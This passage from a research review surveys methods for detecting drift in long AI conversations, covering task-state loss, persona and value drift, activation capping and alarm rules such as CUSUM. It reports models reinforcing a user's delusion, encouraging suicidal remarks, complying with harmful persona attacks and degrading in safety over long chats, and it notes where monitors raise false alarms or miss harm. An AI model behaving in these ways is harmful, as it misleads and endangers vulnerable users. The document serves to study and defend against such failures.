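*Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, proposes an Intent Drift Score for conversations that gradually depart from what the user wants. The score combines signals about meaning, structure and timing. It is prefix-monotone, which means it can move in only one direction as the conversation gets longer. This suits live monitoring, because a later turn cannot cancel an earlier warning, but the score also cannot return to normal after the conversation recovers.

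The score had a correlation above 0.82 with human ratings and detected drift earlier than BLEU and ROUGE, which measure word overlap with a reference text. BLEU and ROUGE are weak baselines because harmless rewording also reduces word overlap. The correlation does not show how many healthy conversations a system using the score would interrupt at a useful threshold.

Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, ignore meaning and measure how strongly each message depends on the last. They propose two quantities. *Communication closure* holds if the information that the software passes on at one turn is what actually reaches the next prompt. It would fail if a program that shortens the history dropped the allergy by mistake. The other quantity is the *normalized conditional action contribution*:

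ε = 1 − H(S′ | S, A) / H(S′ | S)

From the model's side, S is the user's message, A is the model's reply and S′ is the user's next message. H is entropy, the remaining uncertainty about S′. Suppose four kinds of next message are equally likely once S is known, so H is 2 bits. If the reply narrows them to two, 1 bit remains and ε is 0.5.

When the researchers replaced messages with others from the same conversation, the measured contribution fell by 87–92%. The measure therefore responds to whether messages belong together, and it needs no labelled examples of failure. However, only 25 of 58 conversations between a person and a model gave a clear reading for the model's side, and all 58 came from one person. Closure held automatically in all the logs, so the researchers could not test whether it detects faults.

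Hafez and colleagues have not measured a false-alarm rate or a detection delay, and they note that neither measures whether the task succeeds. The father's objection to the peanut noodles depends heavily on the reply that provoked it, so the contribution could be high just when the task has gone wrong.

### Reciting a rule while breaking it

Losing the task state sounds like forgetting, but a model can often repeat the constraint that it is violating. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, call this *State Integrity Collapse*. They tested it as follows:

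1. The user sets a standing rule, such as "all responses in exactly three bullet points".
2. The conversation continues with related questions that never repeat the rule but make it tempting to break, for example by inviting a long answer.
3. The researchers split the conversation into two copies. In one copy the user asks the next question, and in the other the user asks the model to state the rule.

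Because the recall question appears in a separate copy, it cannot remind the model of the rule before it answers.

Seven models each took 125 tests. To succeed, a model had to both answer the question and keep the rule. Success rates ranged from 62.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. In 70 of the 79 failures (88.6%), the model could still state the rule. Gemini accounted for 47 of the failures, but the share was similar without it, at 27 of 32 (84.4%). Some of these cases may not involve a broken rule, because an answer that kept the rule but handled the question badly also counted as a failure.

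The main results barely show the decline over time that the word "collapse" suggests. Average success was 90.9% at the third turn and 90.0% at the twelfth. In longer tests without Gemini, the models could state every numerical limit at turn 50 but followed only 79.2% of them. All five violations were counting errors within the reply. A model can also miscount in a new conversation, so the length of the dialogue may not have contributed much to these errors.

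These results still rule out asking the model to repeat its instructions as a health check, because a model that repeats them correctly may not follow them in its next answer. A monitor has to compare the answer with the rule, using either a short program, such as one that counts bullet points, or a judge that is given the rule.

The rule also has to be current. When Zhu and Yuan kept reminding models of a rule that the user had since changed, the models enforced the old one in 74.3% of cases. A monitor with an outdated list of rules would likewise raise an alarm when the assistant correctly followed the new rule.

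### When users change their minds

A language model has no built-in way to replace an old value with a new one, so both stay in the context. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) examined the internal activations of eight models after users had changed a detail, such as a place or time. Probes applied at the points where the user had given each value identified the old one correctly in 87–90% of cases and the new one in 89–94%. Just before the model acted, a probe for which value was current scored only 48–58%, compared with 50% for guessing.

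The old value also still affected behaviour. Hiding it from the model changed the model's preference between the two values, though less than half as much as when the old value was current. The larger models were better at choosing the right value, even when the probe could not identify it.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, measured how changing requirements during a conversation affects task performance. They gave eight models 125 tasks, including programming, arithmetic and database queries. In one condition, the model received the final task in a single message. In another, a simulated user arrived at the same task by adding, replacing and withdrawing requirements. Claude Opus 4.7 fully solved 59% of the tasks when given in a single message but 18% in the hardest dialogues. The drop ranged from 34 to 45 percentage points across the eight models.

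A control experiment separated the effect of these revisions from the effect of conversation length. The first message stated the whole task, and the remaining turns only confirmed that nothing had changed. The average score was 0.734, close to the 0.778 for a single message and far above the 0.469 for dialogues with revisions. The hardest dialogues averaged about 37 turns and contained many changes of mind, so ordinary users would probably see a smaller drop.

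Shortening the history did not reliably help, because a summary can include both an old requirement and its replacement. On dialogues of medium difficulty, two programs that compress the history scored 0.354 and 0.392, compared with 0.367 for the full history. Adding a separate list of current requirements raised the score to 0.467, and a perfect list raised it to 0.549. The old dialogue still remained in the context, and the score stayed well below the 0.778 for a single message.

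### Accuracy that falls without a warning

If a model has the wrong task state, its replies can agree with each other perfectly well. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested whether common measures of reply quality warn of this. The experiments varied what the model read before each reply:

- *Dialogue history* contains all the user's messages and all the model's earlier replies.
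- *Fresh prefix* contains all the user's messages but none of the model's replies.
- *Verified state summary* contains the latest message and the exact current state, which a separate program has calculated.

For example, suppose a user reports in one message that warehouse B has received 40 crates of a part, and in the next asks how many crates of that part the warehouse now holds. With the dialogue history, the model reads the whole conversation, including any wrong totals it gave earlier, while the verified state summary gives it only the correct stock record and the question.

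A short experiment tested models on 48 arithmetic problems with and without their own earlier replies in the context. The user revealed each problem over four to nine turns. GPT-4o-mini solved 69% of the problems with its replies and 90% without them. Mistral-7B solved 6% with its replies and 35% without them, and when they were included it often kept asking for more information after it had received everything. Llama 4 Scout also did worse with its replies, but the difference was not statistically significant.

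The main experiment used 100-turn dialogues about budgets, warehouse stock, laboratory supplies and project schedules. Each turn changed the state and asked a question with an exact answer. Three models each went through 30 dialogues with the dialogue history and 30 with the verified state summary.

| Model | History, turns 1–5 | History, turns 6–20 | History, turns 21–100 | State summary, turns 21–100 |
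|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

In dialogues where the questions stayed easy throughout, accuracy after turn 20 was 10–14% with the history and 82–86% with the summary, so harder questions do not explain the fall.

For GPT-4o-mini, Şenol also followed three quality measures that do not require the right answer:

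| Measure | What it compares | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The answer with the correct one | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Stability | The wording of three replies to the same context | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Coherence | Neighbouring steps within a reply, for contradictions | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Consistency | The final answers of the three replies | 0.79 | 0.64 |

Stability rose because the replies became more alike. A model with the wrong stock total can reach the same wrong answer three times by the same valid steps. A monitor watching for falling stability would have been less likely to raise an alarm at the end than at the start. Consistency eventually fell, but between turns 6 and 15 it rose while accuracy halved.

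The decline is also hard to detect statistically because it starts immediately. Most detectors use the early turns as their baseline, and accuracy had already collapsed by turn 20. Şenol therefore also tested detectors on the dialogues with state summaries, where accuracy changed only when the questions became harder or easier. For Llama, a threshold on coherence flagged 11 of the 18 dialogues with such a change and 6 of the 12 without one, a false-alarm rate of 50%. For Gemma, it flagged 16 of the 18 with a change and 3 of the 12 without one, a false-alarm rate of 25%.

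Even a monitor that knew whether each answer was correct would learn little from a single conversation. Suppose accuracy is normally p₀ = 0.8 and falls to p₁. A check on the last n answers, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the fall, requires a drop of at least:

p₀ − p₁ ≥ (1.645 · σ₀ + 0.842 · σ₁) / √n, where σᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

With 20 answers from one conversation, the smallest detectable drop is about 0.24. Combining six conversations gives 120 answers and lowers it to 0.10. If the monitor repeats the check on every turn from 34 to 100 and keeps the same overall chance of a false alarm, the smallest detectable drop in one conversation rises to 0.38. Combining conversations can therefore show that a product has become less reliable, but not which user needs help.

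The long experiment does not isolate the cause of the decline, because the summary simultaneously shortens the context, removes earlier errors and does some of the bookkeeping for the model. The models tested are also old. Şenol excluded the stronger Gemma 4 31B because the questions were too easy for it in single-turn tests, so the experiment does not show how it would perform over 100 turns.

Şenol suggests that giving the model the same question without its history and comparing the answers may work better as a signal. A related measure in the short experiment checked whether the model was ready to answer sooner without its own replies. This measure had an AUROC of only 0.627 and detected the delay only after the delay had begun.

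### Predicting failure from part of a dialogue

Another approach is to learn from past conversations which beginnings tend to lead to failure. For TRACER, Nourbakhsh and colleagues cut each recorded dialogue after every turn and labelled everything up to that point with the outcome of the whole dialogue. A failed dialogue of ten turns gives ten training examples of failure, including one that contains only the first turn.

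An invented example shows how TRACER calculates its five features. A user asks for a cheap hotel in the north, then an expensive one, then a cheap one again. On the fourth turn the user asks for an Italian restaurant, and on the fifth specifies the city centre.

| Feature | Calculation | Value after turn 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillation | Number of details that have had at least three successive values | 1 (hotel price) |
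| Coverage | Share of the current topic's required details in the record | 2/3, if a restaurant needs a cuisine, area and price |
| Conflicts | Number of turns that replace a value and have a similarity below 0.3 to a sentence stating the old value | 0, 1 or 2 |
| Filling speed | Growth in the number of recorded details over two turns, divided by two | (4 − 2) / 2 = 1 |
| Topics | Number of different topics so far | 2 |

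The number of conflicts depends on the embeddings, which handle opposites poorly, so it can be too low. "Make it an expensive one" contradicts "The price range is cheap", but the two sentences may be too similar to count as a conflict because both are about price.

With correct records of the user's wishes, the features alone had an AUROC of 0.623 and the text of the record alone had 0.692, compared with 0.741 for the two together. The prediction improved as more of the dialogue became available:

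| Part of the dialogue available | AUROC | Failing dialogues caught so far |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.666 | 14% |
| 50% | 0.722 | 26% |
| 75% | 0.811 | 44% |
| 100% | 0.819 | 54% |

When TRACER caught a failure at its chosen threshold, it did so by the halfway point of the dialogue in about half of cases, which left time to act. Other failing dialogues seemed normal until their last few turns.

TRACER's main training data came from conversations between two people, one of whom played the assistant, so it may have learned patterns that differ from a language model's mistakes. Without retraining, it did no better than guessing on another collection of bookings and enquiries, but it reached an AUROC of 0.771 on customer-service dialogues. A developer would have to test it on conversations from the actual product.

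Nourbakhsh and colleagues tried recovery messages on the recorded dialogues. Messages from fixed templates scored 0.376 for addressing the problem behind the alarm, while those from a small language model were fluent but scored 0.011 because they rarely asked for the missing information. No user received either kind, so the results do not show whether the messages would have recovered a conversation.

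Most turns in a failed dialogue are harmless, so labelling all of them as failures is crude. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, asked three language models to rate how relevant each turn was to the eventual failure. Across five datasets, only 4.7–11.3% of turns received a high rating, and the first such turn came, on average, 59–84% of the way through the dialogue. A smaller check with human raters found the same pattern.

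Their monitor learns which turns matter from the final outcomes alone, an approach called *weak supervision* because nobody labels the individual turns. During training, it gives each turn k a risk score sₖ and a weight πₖ, and the weights add up to 1:

r = Σ πₖ · sₖ

Suppose three turns have risk scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Their plain average is 0.4, but weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 give 0.75. The weights depend on the complete conversation, so the researchers train another small network to estimate them from the turns so far. They combine the result with a simpler predictor that, like TRACER, learns from parts of dialogues labelled with the final outcome. On customer-support conversations, this raised the best accuracy from 69.5% to 81.3%.

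The full system also learns when to raise the alarm, with a setting that balances accuracy against how early the alarm comes. The table compares the system's best accuracy, regardless of how early the alarm came, with that of a large model asked after each turn to estimate the chance of failure.

| Dataset | Small trained monitor | Large model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 87.4% | 87.2% |
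| Appointment booking | 80.8% | 72.7% |
| Persuading people to donate | 77.5% | 71.6% |
| AppWorld (agents using apps) | 78.8% | 78.5% |
| ALFWorld (agents in a simulated home) | 94.3% | 96.6% |

The small monitor matched or beat the judge on four datasets, and each check cost about 1/1,100 to 1/3,700 as much as one with GPT-5.2. It also doesn't need a record of the user's wishes, which was a major source of error for TRACER. However, it needs past conversations with known outcomes, and it may need retraining if the product or model changes. A judge is easier to start with when no such data exist.

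The results from Baidya and colleagues also suggest that a monitor that reads only the text can give little early warning if the main evidence of failure appears two-thirds of the way through. The model's internal activations might contain earlier evidence. In *Goal-Drift Probes*, presented at ICML in 2026, probes on a small Qwen agent predicted failure three steps ahead with an AUROC of 0.989. The agent worked in ALFWorld, where text-based monitors already do well, so the probes' advantage may be smaller on harder tasks.

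## Drift in persona and values

An assistant can keep every fact about its task straight and still change character. If the cooking assistant had remembered the peanut allergy, it would have given the father safe recipes while acting like a bully.

Persona drift and value drift are both gradual movements away from a stated reference. *Persona drift* affects the model's tone and how it describes itself, while *value drift* affects what it will help with and how much weight it gives to the user's safety.

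### The choice of reference

The same conversation can count as drift against one reference and not against another.

| Reference | What counts as drift | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Departing from the developer's instructions | Covers only what the developer wrote down |
| Published policy | Departing from the standards the model's maker has announced | A person or a judge has to interpret it |
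| The model's own first replies | Departing from how the conversation began | Counts improvements as drift and accepts a bad start |
| Another model | Departing from what a stronger model would write | The stronger model can be wrong |

*SPASM* (2026) measures drift by asking a simulated persona questions, such as what motivates it at this stage of its life, before a conversation and again as it goes on. The drift score is the embedding distance between the initial and later answers.

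Suppose the cooking assistant is polite at first, but by the thirtieth message it jokes with the father and asks how his daughter is. It has drifted from its first replies but still follows a system prompt that asks for patience and plain speech. It would violate a policy against encouraging emotional dependence only if the friendliness went that far. Drift like this is common. *White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI*, presented at an ICLR workshop in 2026, found that the open model Gemma-2-27B-it copied the personality of simulated users without being instructed to.

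A good argument can also change a model's behavior. Suppose the assistant refuses to discuss wild mushrooms, and the father replies that he is going picking with an expert and would be safer if he knew the poisonous lookalikes. The assistant agrees and describes them. If the policy allows safety information, the second reply follows it more closely than the first did. Evaluators can check this kind of change by giving the whole argument to a fresh copy of the model in a single message. If the fresh copy also agrees, the argument was probably enough. If the model agrees only after forty messages of pressure, the pressure is a more likely cause.

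The choice of what to compare a model's replies against matters most when the model comes to endorse a user's delusion. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a test conversation in which the user grew convinced that the open model Qwen 3 32B was becoming conscious. The model hedged at first, but by the time the user mentioned worried relatives, it was replying, "You're not losing touch with reality." Something similar happened to Allan Brooks, a ChatGPT user who came to believe that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. A system prompt about recipes or coding would probably not cover this. Comparing later replies with the first ones would reveal the change, but a monitor that compared only neighbouring replies could miss it because each step is small. Checking replies against a policy on reinforcing delusions gives the clearest result.

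A conversation can also go wrong without any drift. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of a user who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and plans to drive around the clock. ChatGPT might take this as play and encourage it. If it did so from its first reply onward, a monitor that compared later replies with the first would not flag the problem.

### Drift from the system prompt

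An early measurement came from Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, one in the role of the user, and gave each copy its own system prompt. The test worked as follows:

1. The copies talk for eight rounds. One might have the instruction "Always reply in French".
2. The researchers go back to each round and replace the user's message with a probe question, such as what to do in London as a tourist.
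3. A short program scores the new answer, for example by estimating the probability that it is in French.

As in Zhu and Yuan's test, the probes never enter the original conversation. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its system prompt less and less over the eight rounds, and GPT-3.5 also drifted. LLaMA2 also began to follow the instructions given to the copy simulating the user. For example, if that copy was instructed to be joyful, the assistant became more joyful too, although it was never given that instruction.

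Li and colleagues suspected that the model's attention to the system prompt was declining. In a smaller LLaMA2 model, the share of attention on the prompt stayed almost constant within a reply but dropped from one turn to the next. To counter this, they raised the share from π to πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1. With π = 0.09 and k = 0.5, the share rises to 0.3.

The attention method made the model follow its prompt for longer, but somewhat lowered its accuracy on a general knowledge test. It worked better early in the conversation, while repeating the system prompt before the user's messages worked better later on. These results don't prove that fading attention caused the drift, since extra emphasis on an instruction could help whatever the cause. The models are several generations old, so the eight-round figure is weak evidence of how soon a current model would drift.

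### The Assistant Axis

Many conversations have no detailed description of a persona to drift from. The model still has a default character, which its maker gave it in training, and Lu and colleagues looked for that character in the activations of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They found it in five steps:

1. They listed 275 roles, such as a gamer, an oracle and a hive, with five system prompts for each.
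2. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role.
3. A judge removed the answers in which the model did not play the role.
4. The researchers averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get one list of numbers, or vector, per role. They did the same for the model's answers as its ordinary self.
5. They subtracted the average of the role vectors from the ordinary vector.

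The result is a direction that they call the *Assistant Axis*:

v = (average activation as the Assistant) − (average activation over the roles)

A new reply's position on the axis is the dot product of its activations h with v. Suppose activations had only two numbers, the Assistant's average was (3, 1) and the roles' average was (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), which gives v = (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. A reply with activations (1.5, 4) would then have a position of 1.5, a quarter of the way from the roles' average at 1 to the Assistant's at 3.

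The researchers found nearly the same direction when they looked for the main way in which the role vectors differed from one another, so the axis was not just a product of this subtraction. Consultants and reviewers were at one end, and ghosts and bards were at the other. Pushing the activations away from the Assistant changed what the models wrote. When asked for its name while working as a debugger, Qwen normally gave its real one, but after a push it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with more than ten years of experience. Stronger pushes often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

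Lu and colleagues then had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but moved much further away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The messages that moved them most included demands that the model reflect on its own workings, questions about what its experience feels like, and disclosures of distress. Requests for a particular author's voice had the same effect, so a model far from the Assistant end may be doing what the user asked.

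A regression on the embedding of the latest user message alone explained 53–77% of the variation in the model's next position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The model's position therefore seems to depend more on the user's latest message than on its own previous position.

Models also tended to comply with harmful requests more often when they were further from the Assistant. The researchers gave a model a role and an unrelated question, then asked it for something harmful. The distance of the first reply from the Assistant end correlated with compliance at 0.39–0.52. Distance does not determine the outcome, since the demon role complied more often than the angel role even though both are about equally far from the Assistant.

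### Limiting the activations

If drifting away from the Assistant makes harm more likely, preventing the movement might reduce it. Lu and colleagues call their method *activation capping*:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position and τ is the lowest position allowed. If v has length 1, τ is 5 and the position is 3, then the minimum of 3 − 5 and 0 is −2, so the formula adds 2v to h and the position becomes 5. If the position were 6, the minimum would be 0 and h would not change.

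The researchers tested capping on 1,100 prompts that asked a model to adopt a harmful persona and then made a harmful request. Without capping, these attacks succeeded 65–89% of the time across the three models. In Qwen and Llama, the best setting reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. That setting applied capping to eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

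The 60% is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the best setting using the same attacks and ability tests. The attacks also change the persona in one step, whereas drift is gradual. The evidence on drift itself comes from a few conversations that the researchers replayed with the same user messages. With capping, Qwen no longer endorsed the user's theory about its consciousness, and Llama recognised suicidal remarks that it had encouraged without capping.

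None of the four tests measured creative writing or role-play, the abilities that a limit on persona seems most likely to damage. For example, a villain in a novel might start to sound like a consultant. The chosen limit was also close to the average position of ordinary Assistant replies, so capping probably alters many healthy replies slightly. The cap is always active, whether or not a problem has been detected.

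### Reading activations or reading text

The workshop paper *White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI* explores using the same measurements for monitoring. It measured Gemma's activations along several personality scales during 2,940 simulated conversations. Users with contrasting styles, such as ironic and diplomatic, shifted the model's positions on these scales 3.4–6.4 standard deviations apart. The difference also showed in the text, and a separate judge confirmed it.

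A signal that strong can still cause false alarms. With neutral users, the topic of conversation explained 53–64% of the variation on the same scales. Creative writing and politics, for example, were at opposite ends of a scale from agreeable to antagonistic. An alarm with one threshold for all topics could go off just because a user moved from a short story to an election. The monitor needs a baseline for each kind of conversation, and a separate check for whether a shift is harmful or only a change of tone.

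It also needs the model's activations, which companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI do not give to ordinary customers. Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, describes a monitor for coding agents that needs only text. It compares each user message with *anchors*, short sentences that describe good practice or known mistakes. A good anchor might describe checking a live website after an update, and a bad one might describe assuming that the update worked. The score uses the three most similar anchors of each kind:

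score = (average similarity to good anchors) − (average similarity to bad anchors)

For example, similarities of 0.45, 0.42 and 0.39 to the good anchors average 0.42, and similarities of 0.50, 0.47 and 0.44 to the bad anchors average 0.47. The score is the difference, −0.05, which is below the threshold of −0.032, so the monitor adds a warning to what the agent reads. A similarity of at least 0.538 to any one bad anchor also triggers the warning.

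The wording of the anchors mattered more than the choice of embedding model. With general maxims such as "simplicity over cleverness", the AUROC was 0.51, about the same as guessing. Rewriting them as concrete actions raised it to 0.79, and a better embedding model raised it further to 0.84. Wang then added ten anchors based on mistakes in the test set and reached 0.92, which is too favourable because the monitor was scored on the same test set. The paper's abstract gives 0.83 for separate messages from real coding sessions, but the section on that test leaves the results for later, so this figure has little support.

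About 80% of the false alarms in Wang's own sessions came from automatic system messages that the monitor had treated as the user's, and a simple filter removed them. Nautilus Compass also never processes the agent's replies, which is a harder problem. It can detect a request that resembles an earlier mistake, but not whether the agent has made it. In the cooking conversation, it would process the father's polite questions but not the chef's insults.

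The user's messages alone can still help detect drift, since Lu and colleagues could predict much of a model's position from the latest one. However, they had to train that prediction on activations, and it estimates the model's likely position rather than checking what the model wrote. A judge that is given the policy and reads the replies would catch the insults.

| | Activation monitor | Nautilus Compass |
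|---|---|---|
| Needs | Access to the model's activations, and a baseline for each topic | User messages and well-written anchors |
| Can detect | A change in the model before it is obvious in the text | Requests that resemble known mistakes |
| Misses | Harm that does not change the measured traits | Bad replies to ordinary messages |
| Likely false alarms | Role-play, changes of topic, a welcome change of tone | System messages, harmless requests with similar wording |

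Wang also tested whether the warnings changed behaviour, using 20 risky prompts and six models. A judge's average score for safe conduct rose from 0.830 to 0.840, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Resistance to inventing past agreements improved from 0.800 to 0.871, but this would no longer be statistically significant after a standard correction for the four kinds of conduct tested. Refusal of destructive actions fell slightly, which could also be due to chance. Wang suggests that the warning may have made a destructive action more prominent by describing it.

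### Two models with no user

Drift can occur without a vulnerable or persistent user. The 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's safety report on the model, describes conversations between two copies of the model with no set topic. In 90–100% of them, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity. Some replies contained only emojis or a description of silence. The word "eternal" appeared in 99.5% of 200 transcripts, and one transcript contained the spiral emoji 2,725 times, so persona drift can end in a loop.

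Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and says it did not intentionally train the model to behave this way. An *attractor* is a state that a process tends towards from many starting points. The model also reached this state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, where it had a specific task or role. When the two copies could end their conversation, they usually ended it after about seven turns, before the spiritual phase.

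*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in a later Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, and in one model each from the Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families. When each of the four talked with itself, the conversation became spiritual or purely symbolic before the halfway point and did not return to other subjects.

One explanation is that each copy responds with slightly more enthusiasm than the other, and neither tempers it. Ko and Geiping (2026) mention this idea in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* but note that the cause remains poorly understood. Their experiments used 20-turn debates on controversial policies. Debates between two copies of the same model tended to end in a region of embedding space characteristic of that model, whatever the topic, and this pattern persisted when the researchers removed the opposing roles. In mixed pairs, some models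 influenced their partners more than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 drew other models towards its habit of commenting on the discussion itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

Whether the spiritual conversations are degenerate depends on their purpose. When two models with no task exchanged spirals, they didn't frustrate anyone's aim. In the safety tests, the model failed because it stopped doing the task it had been given.

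### Whether drift accumulates or levels off

In August 2025, after reports of people using ChatGPT in acute crises, OpenAI stated that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly mention a suicide hotline when a user first expresses intent, but after many messages give an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI didn't say how often this happens or after how many messages, but the statement is still important evidence because the company had access to real conversations and was reporting a weakness in its own product.

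The contrary view is that drift settles at a limited level. Dongre and colleagues measure it with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the next-token predictions of a test model, q, and a reference model, p:

D = Σ q(w) · ln(q(w) / p(w))

The divergence is zero when the predictions agree. If the test model gives two words probabilities of 0.5 each and the reference gives them 0.9 and 0.1, it is about 0.51. Their account of how it changes from turn to turn is:

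Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

The term g is a systematic change that depends on the current divergence, η is random variation and δ is the effect of a reminder. Drift levels off if g pulls the divergence back whenever it becomes large. Suppose g(D) = −0.5 · (D − 10) and the divergence starts at 2. Without noise or reminders, it goes to 6, 8, 9 and 9.5, and settles at 10. After a single reminder that subtracts 4, the divergence returns to 10. A reminder that subtracts 2 on every turn lowers the settled level to 6.

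To test reminders, the researchers had three open models play customers in simulated shopping and airline conversations and restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7. The table gives averages over all turns. The judge scored from 1 to 5 how well the replies matched the customer's goal and character.

| Model | Divergence, no reminder | Divergence, reminders | Judge, no reminder | Judge, reminders |
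|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

Reminders reduced the divergence by 6–12% and raised the judge's scores by 16–27%. Most of the divergence remained, perhaps because much of it reflects ordinary differences between the test models and the reference model, GPT-4.1.

The evidence for a settled level is weaker. In a separate task with eight rewrites of a text, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the change in divergence:

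Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b · Dₜ

The fitted line predicts no change at −a/b, which they take as the settled level. With reminders, this level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for the smaller Llama model but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger one. The level is stable only if b is between −2 and 0, and for the smaller model with reminders b was −2.44, so the line predicts growing swings around 17.6. Also, in a series of only eight turns, even a quantity that wanders without limit tends to produce a negative b.

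Much longer conversations provide some support for a limit. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions with coding agents, the longest with 2,484 user turns. They copied each session at several points and asked the model an unrelated question in each copy, such as which programming language it liked best. They then compared its answer with the one it gave after meaningless filler of the same length. For example, a model that claimed no preferences after filler might choose Python after a real session.

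This difference was already present at the first of ten evenly spaced checkpoints and then declined slightly. Text from an unrelated coding session had a comparable effect, so the kind of text seems to matter more than the accumulated history. The size of the effect is uncertain. The main judge found an average difference of 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 3, but judges from different companies disagreed even about its direction. Models also differed widely, with a difference of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and close to zero for GPT-6 in tests from September 2026. A preference for Python is a much milder change than the one OpenAI described.

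These findings can be compatible. Lu and colleagues found that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message, so the model may respond consistently to each message while the conversation escalates. If the model affirms a user's slightly grander claim, the user may make an even grander one next. Tests that use a fixed list of messages or a coding session would not reveal this, because the user in them does not react to the model being measured.

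Separating the two kinds of drift would require conversations of several hundred turns with users who react, and a fixed policy as the reference. Three comparisons would be especially informative:

- The same probe at many points, in copies of the conversation. Bounded drift would level off, and cumulative drift would continue to grow.
- The latest user message with and without the earlier conversation. If the model's replies are equally bad in both cases, the message is responsible. If they are worse with the history and the gap widens over time, drift is accumulating in the model.
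- A return to ordinary requests after the model has drifted. In one of Lu and colleagues' tests, Qwen played a broker of insider information, moved back towards the Assistant after several practical questions, and then refused a request about fake passports in half of the reruns. Complete recovery would favour bounded drift.

In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues designed a study of whether unsupported premises accumulate. It uses 27 simulated conversations of 12 turns each to compare regular reminders of reality, a single instruction at the start, and no intervention. Twelve turns are enough to compare the interventions but too few to show whether drift continues after a hundred.

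Researchers would also have to count severe failures, because an average can level off while the risk to a user keeps rising. If one in a thousand of a drifted model's replies is dangerous, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one dangerous reply is about 1% after 10 replies and 39% after 500.

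## From a score to an alarm

A monitor scores every turn, and its developer has to choose when those scores should raise an alarm. The simplest rule, raising one whenever a single score crosses a threshold, can cause false alarms because healthy conversations contain odd turns. The father might paste in a long shopping list or make a joke, and the score would jump for one reply and then return to normal.

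Suppose scores are measured in standard deviations above the healthy average and follow a normal distribution. About 8% of healthy turns then score above 1.4. If the monitor raised an alarm at 1.4 and turns were independent, 81% of healthy 20-turn conversations would trigger at least one false alarm. Raising the threshold to 2.5 would reduce this to 12%, but the monitor would miss a conversation in which every reply scored 1.3. A single score that high is weak evidence of a breakdown, but five healthy turns in a row would all score at least 1.3 only about once in 100,000 sets of five.

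### Adding up weak evidence

*CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, is a rule for combining such scores that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

Here z(t) is the score on turn t, and k is the *slack*, an amount that the rule subtracts on every turn so that ordinary variation does not build up. The sum S starts at zero and can't go below it. The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. With k = 0.5 and h = 2.5, five mildly unusual turns give the following:

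| Turn | Score z | z − k | Sum S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.7, alarm |

The alarm comes at turn five although no single score is extreme. If the conversation had recovered after turn three and scored zero from then on, the sum would have fallen to 0.9, then 0.4, then 0. The CUSUM sum can therefore return to zero after a brief problem, whereas the Intent Drift Score is prefix-monotone and never falls as turns are added.

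The sum also shows roughly when the trouble started. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) applies CUSUM to the tokens of a prompt and estimates the start of an attack as the last point where the sum was zero. In the table, the sum was last zero at turn one, so the trouble probably began at turn two.

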